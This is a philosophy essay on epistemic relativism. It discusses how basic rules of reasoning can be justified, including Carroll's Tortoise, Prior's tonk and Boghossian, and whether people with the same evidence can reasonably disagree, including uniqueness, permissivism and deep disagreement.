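The committee came closer to the main question in a note about the view that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a culture's epistemic system. The committee says that this view differs in principle from the view about political and moral values, but treats the two as "of a piece". They need separate arguments, because the two neighbours could share every political and moral value and still disagree about whether a dream is evidence of dry weather.

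## Justifying the most basic rules of reasoning

Suppose each neighbour has to defend their rule. The one with the gauge says its readings have usually matched the puddles on the lawn, and assumes that a method which has worked will go on working. If someone questions that assumption, the obvious answer is that relying on it has worked so far, but this answer uses the same assumption. The dreamer can give a similarly circular defence by saying they once dreamt that dreams are reliable.

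Boghossian counts this problem among the main attractions of relativism. The argument is roughly this:

1. Any defence of a basic rule of reasoning uses that rule, or another rule that depends on it.
2. A defence that uses the rule it defends doesn't justify the rule.
3. So nobody can justify a basic rule.
4. If nobody can justify a basic rule, no set of basic rules is more correct than any other.
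5. Therefore, no set of basic rules is more correct than any other.

The fourth step does not follow, because a rule might always lead from truths to truths even if nobody could show that it does, just as a gauge can be accurate before anyone has tested it. The third step is also hard to accept. Boghossian (2001) points out in *Knowledge of Logic* that if nobody can justify modus ponens, it seems that nobody is entitled to reason by it. Every conclusion that depends on deduction would then be unjustified, including the third step. This suggests that one of the first two steps is mistaken, but it does not show which one.

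### Achilles and the Tortoise

A short comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows how hard it is to defend even a simple inference. The Tortoise picks an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant one more claim:

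- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. But it points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, unless they also accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It grants that too, then asks for another claim of the same kind. Months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

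Everything Achilles writes down is another premise, but A and B were already enough to support the conclusion. The Tortoise doesn't draw that conclusion, and writing down another premise can't make it do so. Accepting a rule of inference is therefore different from adding a premise. People accept modus ponens, in the relevant sense, by reasoning in accordance with it. They may also believe that it is valid, but that is a separate state, and many people who reason by the rule have never thought about its validity.

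Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, describes the same lesson in terms of how minds work. A mind that believes X, and believes that X implies Y, also needs some process that adds Y to its beliefs. A rock has no such process, and arguing with it can't give it one. A thinker must therefore start with some ways of reasoning already working. A reader objects in a comment under the post that having to start with some ways of reasoning doesn't show that they are the right ones.

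### Defending a rule by using it

An argument for a rule is rule-circular if it uses that same rule. The standard example for modus ponens relies on the truth table for "if P, then Q", which makes the whole sentence false only when P is true and Q is false:

1. Suppose that P is true and that "if P, then Q" is true.
2. By the truth table, if P is true and "if P, then Q" is true, then Q is true.
3. So Q is true.

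Since P and Q could be any statements, modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. But the step to the third line itself uses modus ponens.

A rule-circular defence of modus ponens differs from ordinary question-begging because none of its premises says that modus ponens is valid. People who may assume their conclusion as a premise can prove anything, but a rule-circular defence can fail. For instance, a neighbour who trusts dreams may dream that dreams are misleading, and then the rule of trusting dreams counts against itself.

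Still, plenty of bad rules survive. A client can defend affirming the consequent in much the same way:

1. Suppose that Q is true and that "if P, then Q" is true.
2. So, by affirming the consequent, P is true.
3. Therefore, whenever the premises of such an argument are true, so is its conclusion.

If sound rules always supported themselves and unsound ones did so nine times in ten, self-support would be only weak evidence that a rule is sound, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The client's defence doesn't answer other objections to the rule. The client still can't sort six tiles into piles of four, which is a reason to give up the rule.

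Counter-induction is harder to dislodge. People who reason inductively expect the future to resemble the past, and a counter-inductive reasoner expects the opposite. Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, imagines drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A well-known inductive rule, due to Laplace, gives the next ball a probability of 5/7 of being red, and a counter-inductive reasoner might say 2/7. If r is the number of red balls so far and w the number of white ones, the two rules are:

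Inductive: P(next ball is red) = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2)

Counter-inductive: P(next ball is red) = (w + 1) / (r + w + 2)

Suppose counter-inductive weather forecasts have been right on 5 of the last 100 days. The probability that tomorrow's forecast will be right is 6/102, or about 0.06, under the inductive rule and 96/102, or about 0.94, under the counter-inductive rule. Someone who follows the counter-inductive rule therefore becomes more confident in the forecasts the more often they fail. Their reasoning, "this method has nearly always failed, so it will probably work next time", has the same structure as "induction has nearly always worked, so it will probably work next time".

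Neither defence should persuade someone who uses the other rule, but the two rules may still differ in reliability. If tomorrow is like the past hundred days, the counter-inductive forecast will probably be wrong, however confident the forecaster is. But anyone who cites those days as evidence that tomorrow will be like them is already reasoning inductively.

The logician Arthur Prior invented an even worse case, the connective "tonk", which has two rules:

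- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule resembles one for "or" and the second one for "and", but together they let you derive anything from anything. "It rained on the second of May" gives you "it rained on the second of May tonk the contractor is a Martian", which gives you "the contractor is a Martian".

Boghossian discusses a rule-circular defence of tonk from Crispin Wright. Its premise is that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, copying a common claim about "and". Suppose that P. Then "P" is true, so by the first tonk rule, "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. By the premise, "P tonk Q" is true. So if P, then P tonk Q, which is the first rule. A similar argument supports the second rule. Anyone who thinks the truth-table argument justifies modus ponens therefore has to explain why this argument doesn't justify tonk.

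### Blind but blameless

Boghossian offers an explanation in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2003). He first asks when someone with justified premises is justified in inferring a conclusion from them. Validity alone isn't enough. Suppose someone learns that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. But someone who has never heard of the theorem and has no other reason to believe the conclusion isn't justified in drawing it.

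Perhaps people must also be able to know, just by thinking about it, that their premises support their conclusion. This leads back to Carroll's problem. Suppose the client knows that every argument of a certain form is valid. To apply this to an argument about the rain, the client has to infer that the argument is valid because it has that form, and must already be justified in making inferences of this kind. Boghossian concludes that people must be justified in making some inferences without being able to say anything to support them, and he calls such reasoning "blind but blameless".

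He identifies these inferences by tying rules to concepts. A client might accept "if it rained, the crew stopped" and "it rained", but see no reason to accept "the crew stopped". This client doesn't seem to understand "if". Suppose that reasoning by modus ponens is part of having that concept. Then nobody could have checked the rule before using it, because without the rule they couldn't have wondered whether it was valid. So it seems unfair to blame anyone for using it unchecked.

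*Knowledge of Logic* uses a similar idea to exclude tonk. On this account, a rule-circular argument justifies a rule only if the rule helps to give some word its meaning, and the tonk rules don't give "tonk" a meaning. When A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no truth table fits both.

Some other words do seem to have a meaning, but their rules are bad. Michael Dummett's example is "boche", an old insult for Germans. To use it in its full sense, people have to infer that anyone German is boche and that anyone boche is cruel. Racists who use the word presumably understand it, but this doesn't justify them in thinking that Germans are cruel. Boghossian adds the invented word "aqua", whose rules say that all water is aqua and that all aqua is H₂O. These rules may never lead from a truth to a falsehood, but nobody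 can learn that water is H₂O just by making up a word.

Boghossian calls such concepts defective, because people can't have them without accepting claims they should be able to question. A careful speaker would use a version that leaves open whether there is any aqua, such as "if there is a substance like that, it is aqua". Nobody can do the same for "if", since they would need "if" to state the careful version. So people have no alternative to using "if" with its ordinary rules, and can't be blamed for it.

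Williamson's main objection is that people can have a concept without accepting the inferences that supposedly go with it. One of his examples, described by Smokrovic, is Vann McGee, an expert on conditionals who clearly knows what "if" means but rejects some instances of modus ponens. Boghossian could reply that having the concept requires accepting only the simpler instances, which McGee does accept. But Williamson also imagines Peter, who understands the sentence "every vixen is a female fox" but doesn't accept it, because he believes there are no vixens. If an odd theory can lead a competent speaker to reject that sentence, it might lead another to reject the simplest instance of modus ponens.

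Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, make a different objection, that facts about concepts can't be the basic explanation of why people are justified in using a rule. They seem right. If I can't think certain thoughts without a rule, that explains why I use it, and perhaps why nobody should blame me, but not why it would lead me to the truth. They suggest that people are justified in using a basic rule because they need it for some project that reason requires of them. In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian himself says that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine the kind of account he had given earlier.

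Even if the account succeeds for "if", it helps little with the case of the two neighbours. Having the concept of rain doesn't seem to require trusting a gauge, and having the concept of a dream certainly doesn't require trusting dreams. People also rely on memory, perception and inference to the best explanation, and it is hard to find concepts that would justify relying on all of these.

### Explaining, adjusting and stopping

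Dummett thought that a rule-circular argument can be worth giving even though it would be useless against a doubter. In a 1991 passage that Boghossian quotes, he says that a philosopher who asks why a law of logic is valid usually doesn't doubt that it is. The philosopher wants an explanation, and can accept one that uses the law. This is close to the distinction between arguments and explanations, since the truth table can explain the validity of modus ponens only to someone who already accepts modus ponens.

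Boghossian says he doesn't understand what it would be to explain why a law of logic is true, unless people made it true by convention, which he thinks they didn't. He may be dismissing such explanations too quickly, since the truth table does seem to show how the validity of modus ponens depends on the meaning of "if". A bigger difficulty is that someone who reasons with tonk can ask for an explanation too, and Wright's argument is one. An explanation of why a rule is valid is correct only if the rule is valid, so it can't help anyone decide which rules are valid. Perhaps for this reason, most defenders of rule-circular arguments want more from them than Dummett claims in his passage. According to *Knowledge of Validity* (Dogramaci, 2010), these defenders think people can use such arguments to justify their own belief that their rules are valid, though not to convert a sceptic.

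Nelson Goodman proposed that people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They give up a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't abandon. For example, a client who infers "P" from "if P, then Q" and "Q" may drop that rule on seeing that it leads to the conclusion that 6 is divisible by 4, because all numbers divisible by 4 are even and 6 is even. John Rawls called the result of such adjustments "reflective equilibrium". Gilbert Harman, who follows Goodman, adds that people don't need to justify the beliefs and methods they start with, only the changes they make.

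This is a good description of how people improve their reasoning, but Boghossian objects that it presupposes some logic. To tell whether a rule conflicts with an inference, you already need rules about what conflicts with what. The method can also leave bad rules in place. A counter-inductive reasoner who isn't troubled by failed forecasts has nothing to adjust, because under their rule past failures are a reason to expect the rule to succeed, and they have no opposing judgements about particular cases. Anyone who thinks this person is still reasoning badly needs a standard other than the fit between the person's own rules and judgements.

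In his posthumous notes *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that some things have to stay fixed for people to question anything else, as hinges stay put while a door turns. The first neighbour can test the gauge by pouring in a measured litre of water, but not while also doubting that water keeps its volume from one minute to the next. Wittgenstein thought that giving reasons ends in "our acting", not in a truth that we see to be certain. This agrees with Carroll's dialogue, in which the Tortoise accepts many truths but draws no conclusion from them.

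The main objection is that this leaves open what may serve as a hinge. The dreamer could call the dream rule a hinge and refuse to discuss it. Schechter and Enoch raise a similar objection to the general idea that some rules are reasonable by default. They ask why inference to the best explanation should have this status when "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation" doesn't, and find it very implausible that the difference has no general explanation. Wittgenstein may be right that every inquiry leaves something unquestioned, but another inquiry can question it. For example, the neighbour who wonders about the water can measure it twice.

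### Arguments that would convince every mind

None of these responses would convince the Tortoise, but this does not show that the rules of reasoning are arbitrary, as some people conclude. An argument can be correct even if it would not convince every possible mind.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* makes a simple case for the first claim. A mind is a physical system, so for any mind that accepts an argument, there could be a very similar system that responds differently. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny man under a trapdoor in the machinery, who climbs out at the crucial moment and switches the mind's "yes" to "no", however good the argument is. He concludes that being compelling "is a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

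The point applies to ordinary facts as much as to logic or morality. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) observes that there are possible minds that would go on believing in a young Earth whatever evidence they saw. Few people would conclude that the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion. To get from the first claim to the second, someone needs a further premise:

1. For every argument, some possible mind wouldn't accept it.
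2. An argument is correct only if every possible mind that considered it would accept it.
3. Therefore, no argument is correct.

The second premise is very hard to believe. It would make Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime incorrect just because someone could build a machine with a little man in it. The proof's premises would still be true, and its conclusion would still follow from them.

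A more attractive premise is that every mind *ought* to be able to recognise a correct argument. Boghossian finds this idea in Thomas Nagel, who describes reasoning as thinking whose correctness should be clear to anybody "looking over my shoulder". But the conclusion no longer follows from this premise. According to the first step, some minds wouldn't accept the argument, but those minds may be failing to do what they ought to. A relativist could reply that nobody can call this a failure without assuming our own rules. That may be true, but it is the original problem of circularity, and the existence of stubborn minds adds nothing to it.

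Boghossian rejects even the weaker premise, if it means that good reasons must have some force from every point of view. He argues that we must have some justification for the basic laws of logic, but that any such justification has to use those laws, so it can't persuade someone who doubts all of them. He concludes that some reasons are genuine but "non-suasive", meaning that they justify a belief but can't persuade a determined sceptic. A sceptic won't accept his first step, but will probably use modus ponens, itself a basic law of logic, to argue against it.

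Caravello (2018), in *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks it is always irrational to rely on a basic principle you know the other person rejects, because doing so shows a failure to see things from their perspective. This is plausible as advice about how to argue. Achilles would have done better to ask what was bothering the Tortoise than to keep adding premises to his notebook. But Caravello also accepts that an argument isn't bad just because it would mean nothing to his mother. If so, Achilles may have been a poor teacher, but he was still right that the two sides of the triangle were equal.

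## Reasonable disagreement

People who disagree about a question, such as whether God exists or what killed the dinosaurs, often grant that "reasonable people can disagree" about it. Sometimes they are just being polite. If they mean it, they think two people can reason well from the same evidence and still reach different conclusions, which sounds like relativism.

Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, denies that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree. According to his uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim: belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. Permissivists think that the same evidence sometimes justifies more than one. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that a single exception would refute the thesis, because it covers every possible body of evidence.

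People with different evidence, such as the client and the contractor with their different flood records, aren't an exception. A better candidate is Gideon Rosen's example of careful paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has observed that two people rarely share all their evidence, so perhaps the paleontologists don't either. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that the relevant evidence is in books and papers they have all read. If everything else they had experienced counted too, even trips to the grocery shop, it would be hard to say that a paleontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher.

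Feldman defends uniqueness with the example of a detective who knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime and has equally strong evidence against each. The detective shouldn't pick a culprit, because the evidence against one suspect is evidence that the other is innocent. This is right, but the evidence in this case is perfectly balanced. Suppose instead that Lefty has embezzled money and Righty may have had an affair, and two detectives disagree about which matters more. Feldman says that the detectives can discuss any reasons they have for their weightings, and that neither should rely on a weighting they have no reason for. A permissivist can reply that the available reasons don't always settle the exact weights.

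### One file and two verdicts

Suppose two surveyors are trying to find out whether a roof leak or condensation made a ceiling damp. They have the same file on 100 damp ceilings in the town, and leaks caused the damp in 20 of them. Only five of the 100 were in houses like this one, and leaks were to blame in three of those five. One surveyor trusts the large sample and starts with a 0.2 probability of a leak. The other trusts the closer match and starts with 0.6.

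A moisture meter then shows that the damp is worst under a joint in the roof. The surveyors agree that this reading has a probability of 0.6 if there is a leak and 0.2 if there isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

| Probability of a leak | Trusts the large sample | Trusts the closer match |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After the reading | 0.43 | 0.82 |

One surveyor now thinks condensation is more likely, while the other thinks a leak is. Both have followed the rules of probability. But neither can conclude that the probability of a leak is only 0.1, because the reading is evidence of a leak and must raise the probability each of them started with.

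*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* uses a similar point against the view that one body of evidence can justify both belief and disbelief. Its argument relies only on likelihoods (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and doesn't restrict anyone's starting probabilities. In the surveyors' case, the reading supports a leak for both of them. The one who still favours condensation does so because of the large sample, despite the reading.

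The example also helps identify less reasonable disagreements. Thomas Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes a finding that people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime tend to move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. Different starting probabilities can't explain this by themselves, because the same evidence moves everyone in the same direction if they agree about the likelihood ratio.

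It seems more likely that the evidence allows the surveyors a little latitude than none. A defender of uniqueness could reply that there is one best way to combine the two samples, even if neither surveyor knows it. Perhaps there is, but somebody would have to say exactly how similar two houses must be. Schoenfield mentions that Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find principles that would fix exact probabilities. Without such principles, it is hard to see why 0.47 would be reasonable and 0.48 a mistake.

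### Why not take a pill?

Roger White, who defended uniqueness in 2005, offers a choice. You can study the evidence about some claim, or you can swallow one of two pills picked at random. One pill will make you believe the claim and the other will make you believe its denial. His argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose that some evidence makes it equally rational to believe a claim and to believe its denial.
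2. Then studying the evidence is no more likely to give you a true belief than taking a random pill.
3. But studying the evidence is more likely to give you a true belief.
4. Therefore, no evidence makes both beliefs equally rational.

Schoenfield rejects the second step. On her version of permissivism, people weigh evidence by their own epistemic standards, and more than one set of standards is reasonable. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. If the pill changes only your belief, you may end up with a belief that your standards count against. If it changes your standards too, it replaces them with standards that, before taking it, you trust less. Either way, you have a reason to refuse it.

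White could ask why you trust your own standards more than others that you admit are equally reasonable. Schoenfield concedes that you have no independent reason to, but says that defenders of uniqueness have no independent reason to trust their standards either. Everyone faces this problem of defending basic rules without using them, but it is more awkward for permissivists, because their opponents can at least say that rival standards are unreasonable.

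Schoenfield also applies her view to people who worry that they hold their religious beliefs only because of where they grew up. She compares them with a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that there was an even chance that someone had drugged their coffee to distort their reasoning. The student should become less confident, because the answer may come from bad reasoning. But if a religious upbringing and a secular one both teach reasonable standards, the believer would have reached a reasonable belief either way, so Schoenfield concludes that the believer needn't become less confident. Her conclusion depends on religious belief being a permissive case, which she assumes but doesn't argue for.

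Kelly suggests a different source of latitude. William James observed that we want to believe truths and avoid errors, and that these goals can conflict. Someone who believes claims more readily will tend to miss fewer truths but make more errors. Kelly thinks people may reasonably balance the two goals differently.

To see how this could work, suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs c, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If p is your confidence in a claim, believing it is worthwhile when

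p > c / (1 + c)

Two clients are each 0.8 confident that rain delayed a repair. One thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good, so their threshold for belief is about 0.67 and they should believe that rain caused the delay. The other thinks a false belief is nine times as bad, so their threshold is 0.9 and they should suspend judgement. Neither should take White's pill, which might make them believe that rain didn't cause the delay, even though both think it probably did.

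This latitude is narrower than the kind White attacks. At 0.8, nobody could reasonably believe that rain was *not* the cause unless they cared so little about error that they should also believe that it was. The latitude is also interest-relative. Once a client has decided how much errors matter, the formula determines the threshold, and the client can be wrong about what that threshold is.

It is less clear that different goals can justify different degrees of confidence. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* discusses a case based on Kelly's, in which two people with the same evidence about an election are 0.7 and 0.6 confident that the Democrat will win. Kelly finds it plausible that their goals could explain the difference, though he doesn't fully endorse the argument. They would then be like two diners who reasonably order different dishes because one prefers salty food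 and the other sweet.

Horowitz objects that the standard measures of accuracy don't work this way. If someone is 0.7 confident and considers changing to x, the expected penalty on the squared measure is

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x²

This is lowest when x is 0.7, so the person should keep their confidence at 0.7. Other standard measures give large errors more or less weight but lead to the same conclusion. Some measures don't, but their results are strange. Adding up the gaps without squaring them, for example, would imply that this person should become completely certain. Horowitz concludes that if the two people have the same evidence and update properly, the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 must come from their starting probabilities. Kelly's point therefore applies better to belief than to confidence.

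### When people have shared their evidence

Feldman became interested in reasonable disagreement while teaching a course on religion. Many of his students thought that their own religious views were true but that their classmates' views were reasonable too. Feldman doubts that this attitude can survive a full discussion between people who are equally intelligent and well informed.

In Feldman's best example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean in the middle of the lawn, and the other sees nobody. Each is reasonable until they tell each other what they see. After that, both know one of them has made a strange mistake, but neither has any reason to think it was the other. Feldman says both should suspend judgement.

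Feldman applies the same reasoning to people who say that an argument just seems right to them. If I know that it seems wrong to someone as capable as I am, I have evidence on both sides, and I can't favour my own impression merely because it is mine. Once people know about each other's starting points, they also need a reason to prefer one, and Feldman doesn't see how they could reasonably keep their own without such a reason.

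Feldman doesn't recommend suspending judgement about everything. He thinks that someone who studies the evidence and still believes in astrology is unreasonable, though he admits it is hard to say exactly what separates astrology from harder cases. He also accepts that his conclusion threatens his own "complacent" atheism.

In *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, Holley (2013) objects that Feldman treats disputes with little shared background as if they were ordinary disputes about evidence. The objection has some merit, because the two people at the window know what good eyesight is and could walk outside to check, while a theist and an atheist may disagree about what would count as checking. Schoenfield would add that a disagreement should worry you if it suggests that you reasoned badly, but not if you already knew that the evidence allowed both views.

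The surveyors are somewhere in between. After comparing notes, each knows that a competent colleague prefers the other sample, which is a good reason to be less sure of their own choice. They might both move to about 0.6. But if both have already considered the case for each sample, it isn't obvious that they must end up with exactly the same number.

Even if Feldman is right, his view does not support relativism, because his advice to suspend judgement is supposed to hold for stubborn people who reject it.

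### Disagreeing about the rules

Goldman thinks an objectivist can accept a kind of relativism. As Feldman and Warfield explain in *Disagreement* (2010), he argues that people in different communities can justifiably accept different principles of reasoning. They may then reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if one community's principles are better.

Suppose the neighbour who trusts dreams grew up in a village where every teacher and doctor said that dreams reveal the weather, and all were reliable about everything else. The neighbour then has good evidence for a bad rule of reasoning, just as someone can have good evidence for a false belief about a river. So the neighbour could be reasonable even though the dream rule is incorrect.

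But we need some standard for saying that the neighbour's evidence is good. If that standard is only the village's own, Goldman's view becomes ordinary relativism. If it is a rule that holds in every village, such as "trust people who have proved reliable", then the neighbours differ more in their evidence than in their most basic rules.

John Rawls was less interested in which rules are correct than in why conscientious people continue to disagree. *Political Liberalism* lists six "burdens of judgement":

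- The evidence may be complex and conflicting.
- People who agree about which considerations are relevant may give them different weights.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
- People's experience of life affects how they assess evidence and values.
- There may be different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, which are hard to compare.
- No society can make room for every value, so people have to choose between them.

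The last two concern values, but the first four could all affect a dispute about a damp ceiling. They explain why people can disagree without being stupid or dishonest. They don't show that the uniqueness thesis is false, because complex evidence may support only one conclusion and still be hard to assess. A person who misjudges it after an honest effort deserves tolerance, which is what Rawls mainly wanted to defend.

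Allan Hazlett goes further, defending the view that people can have reasonable disagreements about religion and politics and recognise them as reasonable. He uses a relativist theory to do so. Schoenfield's permissivism offers another way to reach that view, though her idea that what is reasonable depends on a person's standards is also relativist in a limited sense.

### Deep disagreement

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin claimed that argument is impossible in deep disagreements, though people may still persuade each other by other means. People in an ordinary argument share many beliefs and ways of settling questions. The two sides of a deep disagreement don't share enough of these, because each relies on basic commitments, much like Wittgenstein's hinges, that the other rejects.

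One of his examples is the dispute over job quotas for groups that have suffered discrimination. Supporters may say that society owes these groups compensation. Opponents may reply that society can owe compensation only to individuals, and that quotas can help people who were never discriminated against at the expense of people who never discriminated. The two sides could agree completely about who got which job and still disagree about whether quotas are fair.

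Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people don't need to start with all their common ground, because they often create it by arguing. An opponent of quotas may agree that a factory that polluted a river owes something to the town, including people who moved there later. The opponent then has to explain why a town can have such a claim when other groups can't. A supporter may agree that a quota shouldn't help a millionaire's child, and then has to say how much individual hardship matters. Neither has to change sides, but each has a reason to reconsider a principle that seemed beyond discussion.

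Feldman's advice gives them another rational option. If neither can find any reason to prefer their own principle, they can both suspend judgement about it. That wouldn't settle what an employer should do about quotas, but it would be a reasonable response to the argument.

These replies don't show that argument can always make progress. If the dreaming neighbour rejected puddles, gauges and everyone's memory of the weather, there might be nothing left to appeal to. But such a person would be very unusual. An ordinary dreamer trusts their eyes, so the other neighbour can take them outside and show them the wet lawn. Even if argument failed completely, one of the neighbours could still be right about the rain.

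### Some latitude or anything goes?

Suppose a third surveyor reads the same file and starts with a probability of 0.01 that there is a leak, because the owners are nice people. The meter reading raises this only to about 0.03. This surveyor follows the rules of probability and agrees with the others about the likelihood ratio. If those were the only requirements, this answer would be as reasonable as theirs.

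A permissivist who wants to reject the third surveyor's view needs a further rule, such as that people should learn from relevant past cases. The first two surveyors both do this, in different ways, and nothing in the file shows which way is better. The third ignores both samples and relies on something unrelated to roofs. Permissivists who require only coherent probabilities have no such rule, so they will find it much harder to avoid the conclusion that "anything goes".

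A relativist, who thinks that no epistemic system is more correct than another, will ask why learning from past cases should be a rule for everyone. Permissivists can reject relativism and say that several standards are equally reasonable but many others are worse, even for people who accept them. This doesn't prove relativism wrong, but it shows that the surveyors' disagreement is no evidence for it.

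The surveyors also have less room for reasonable disagreement as they learn more. If they open up the ceiling while it is raining and find water running in through the joint, it will no longer matter which sample they preferred.
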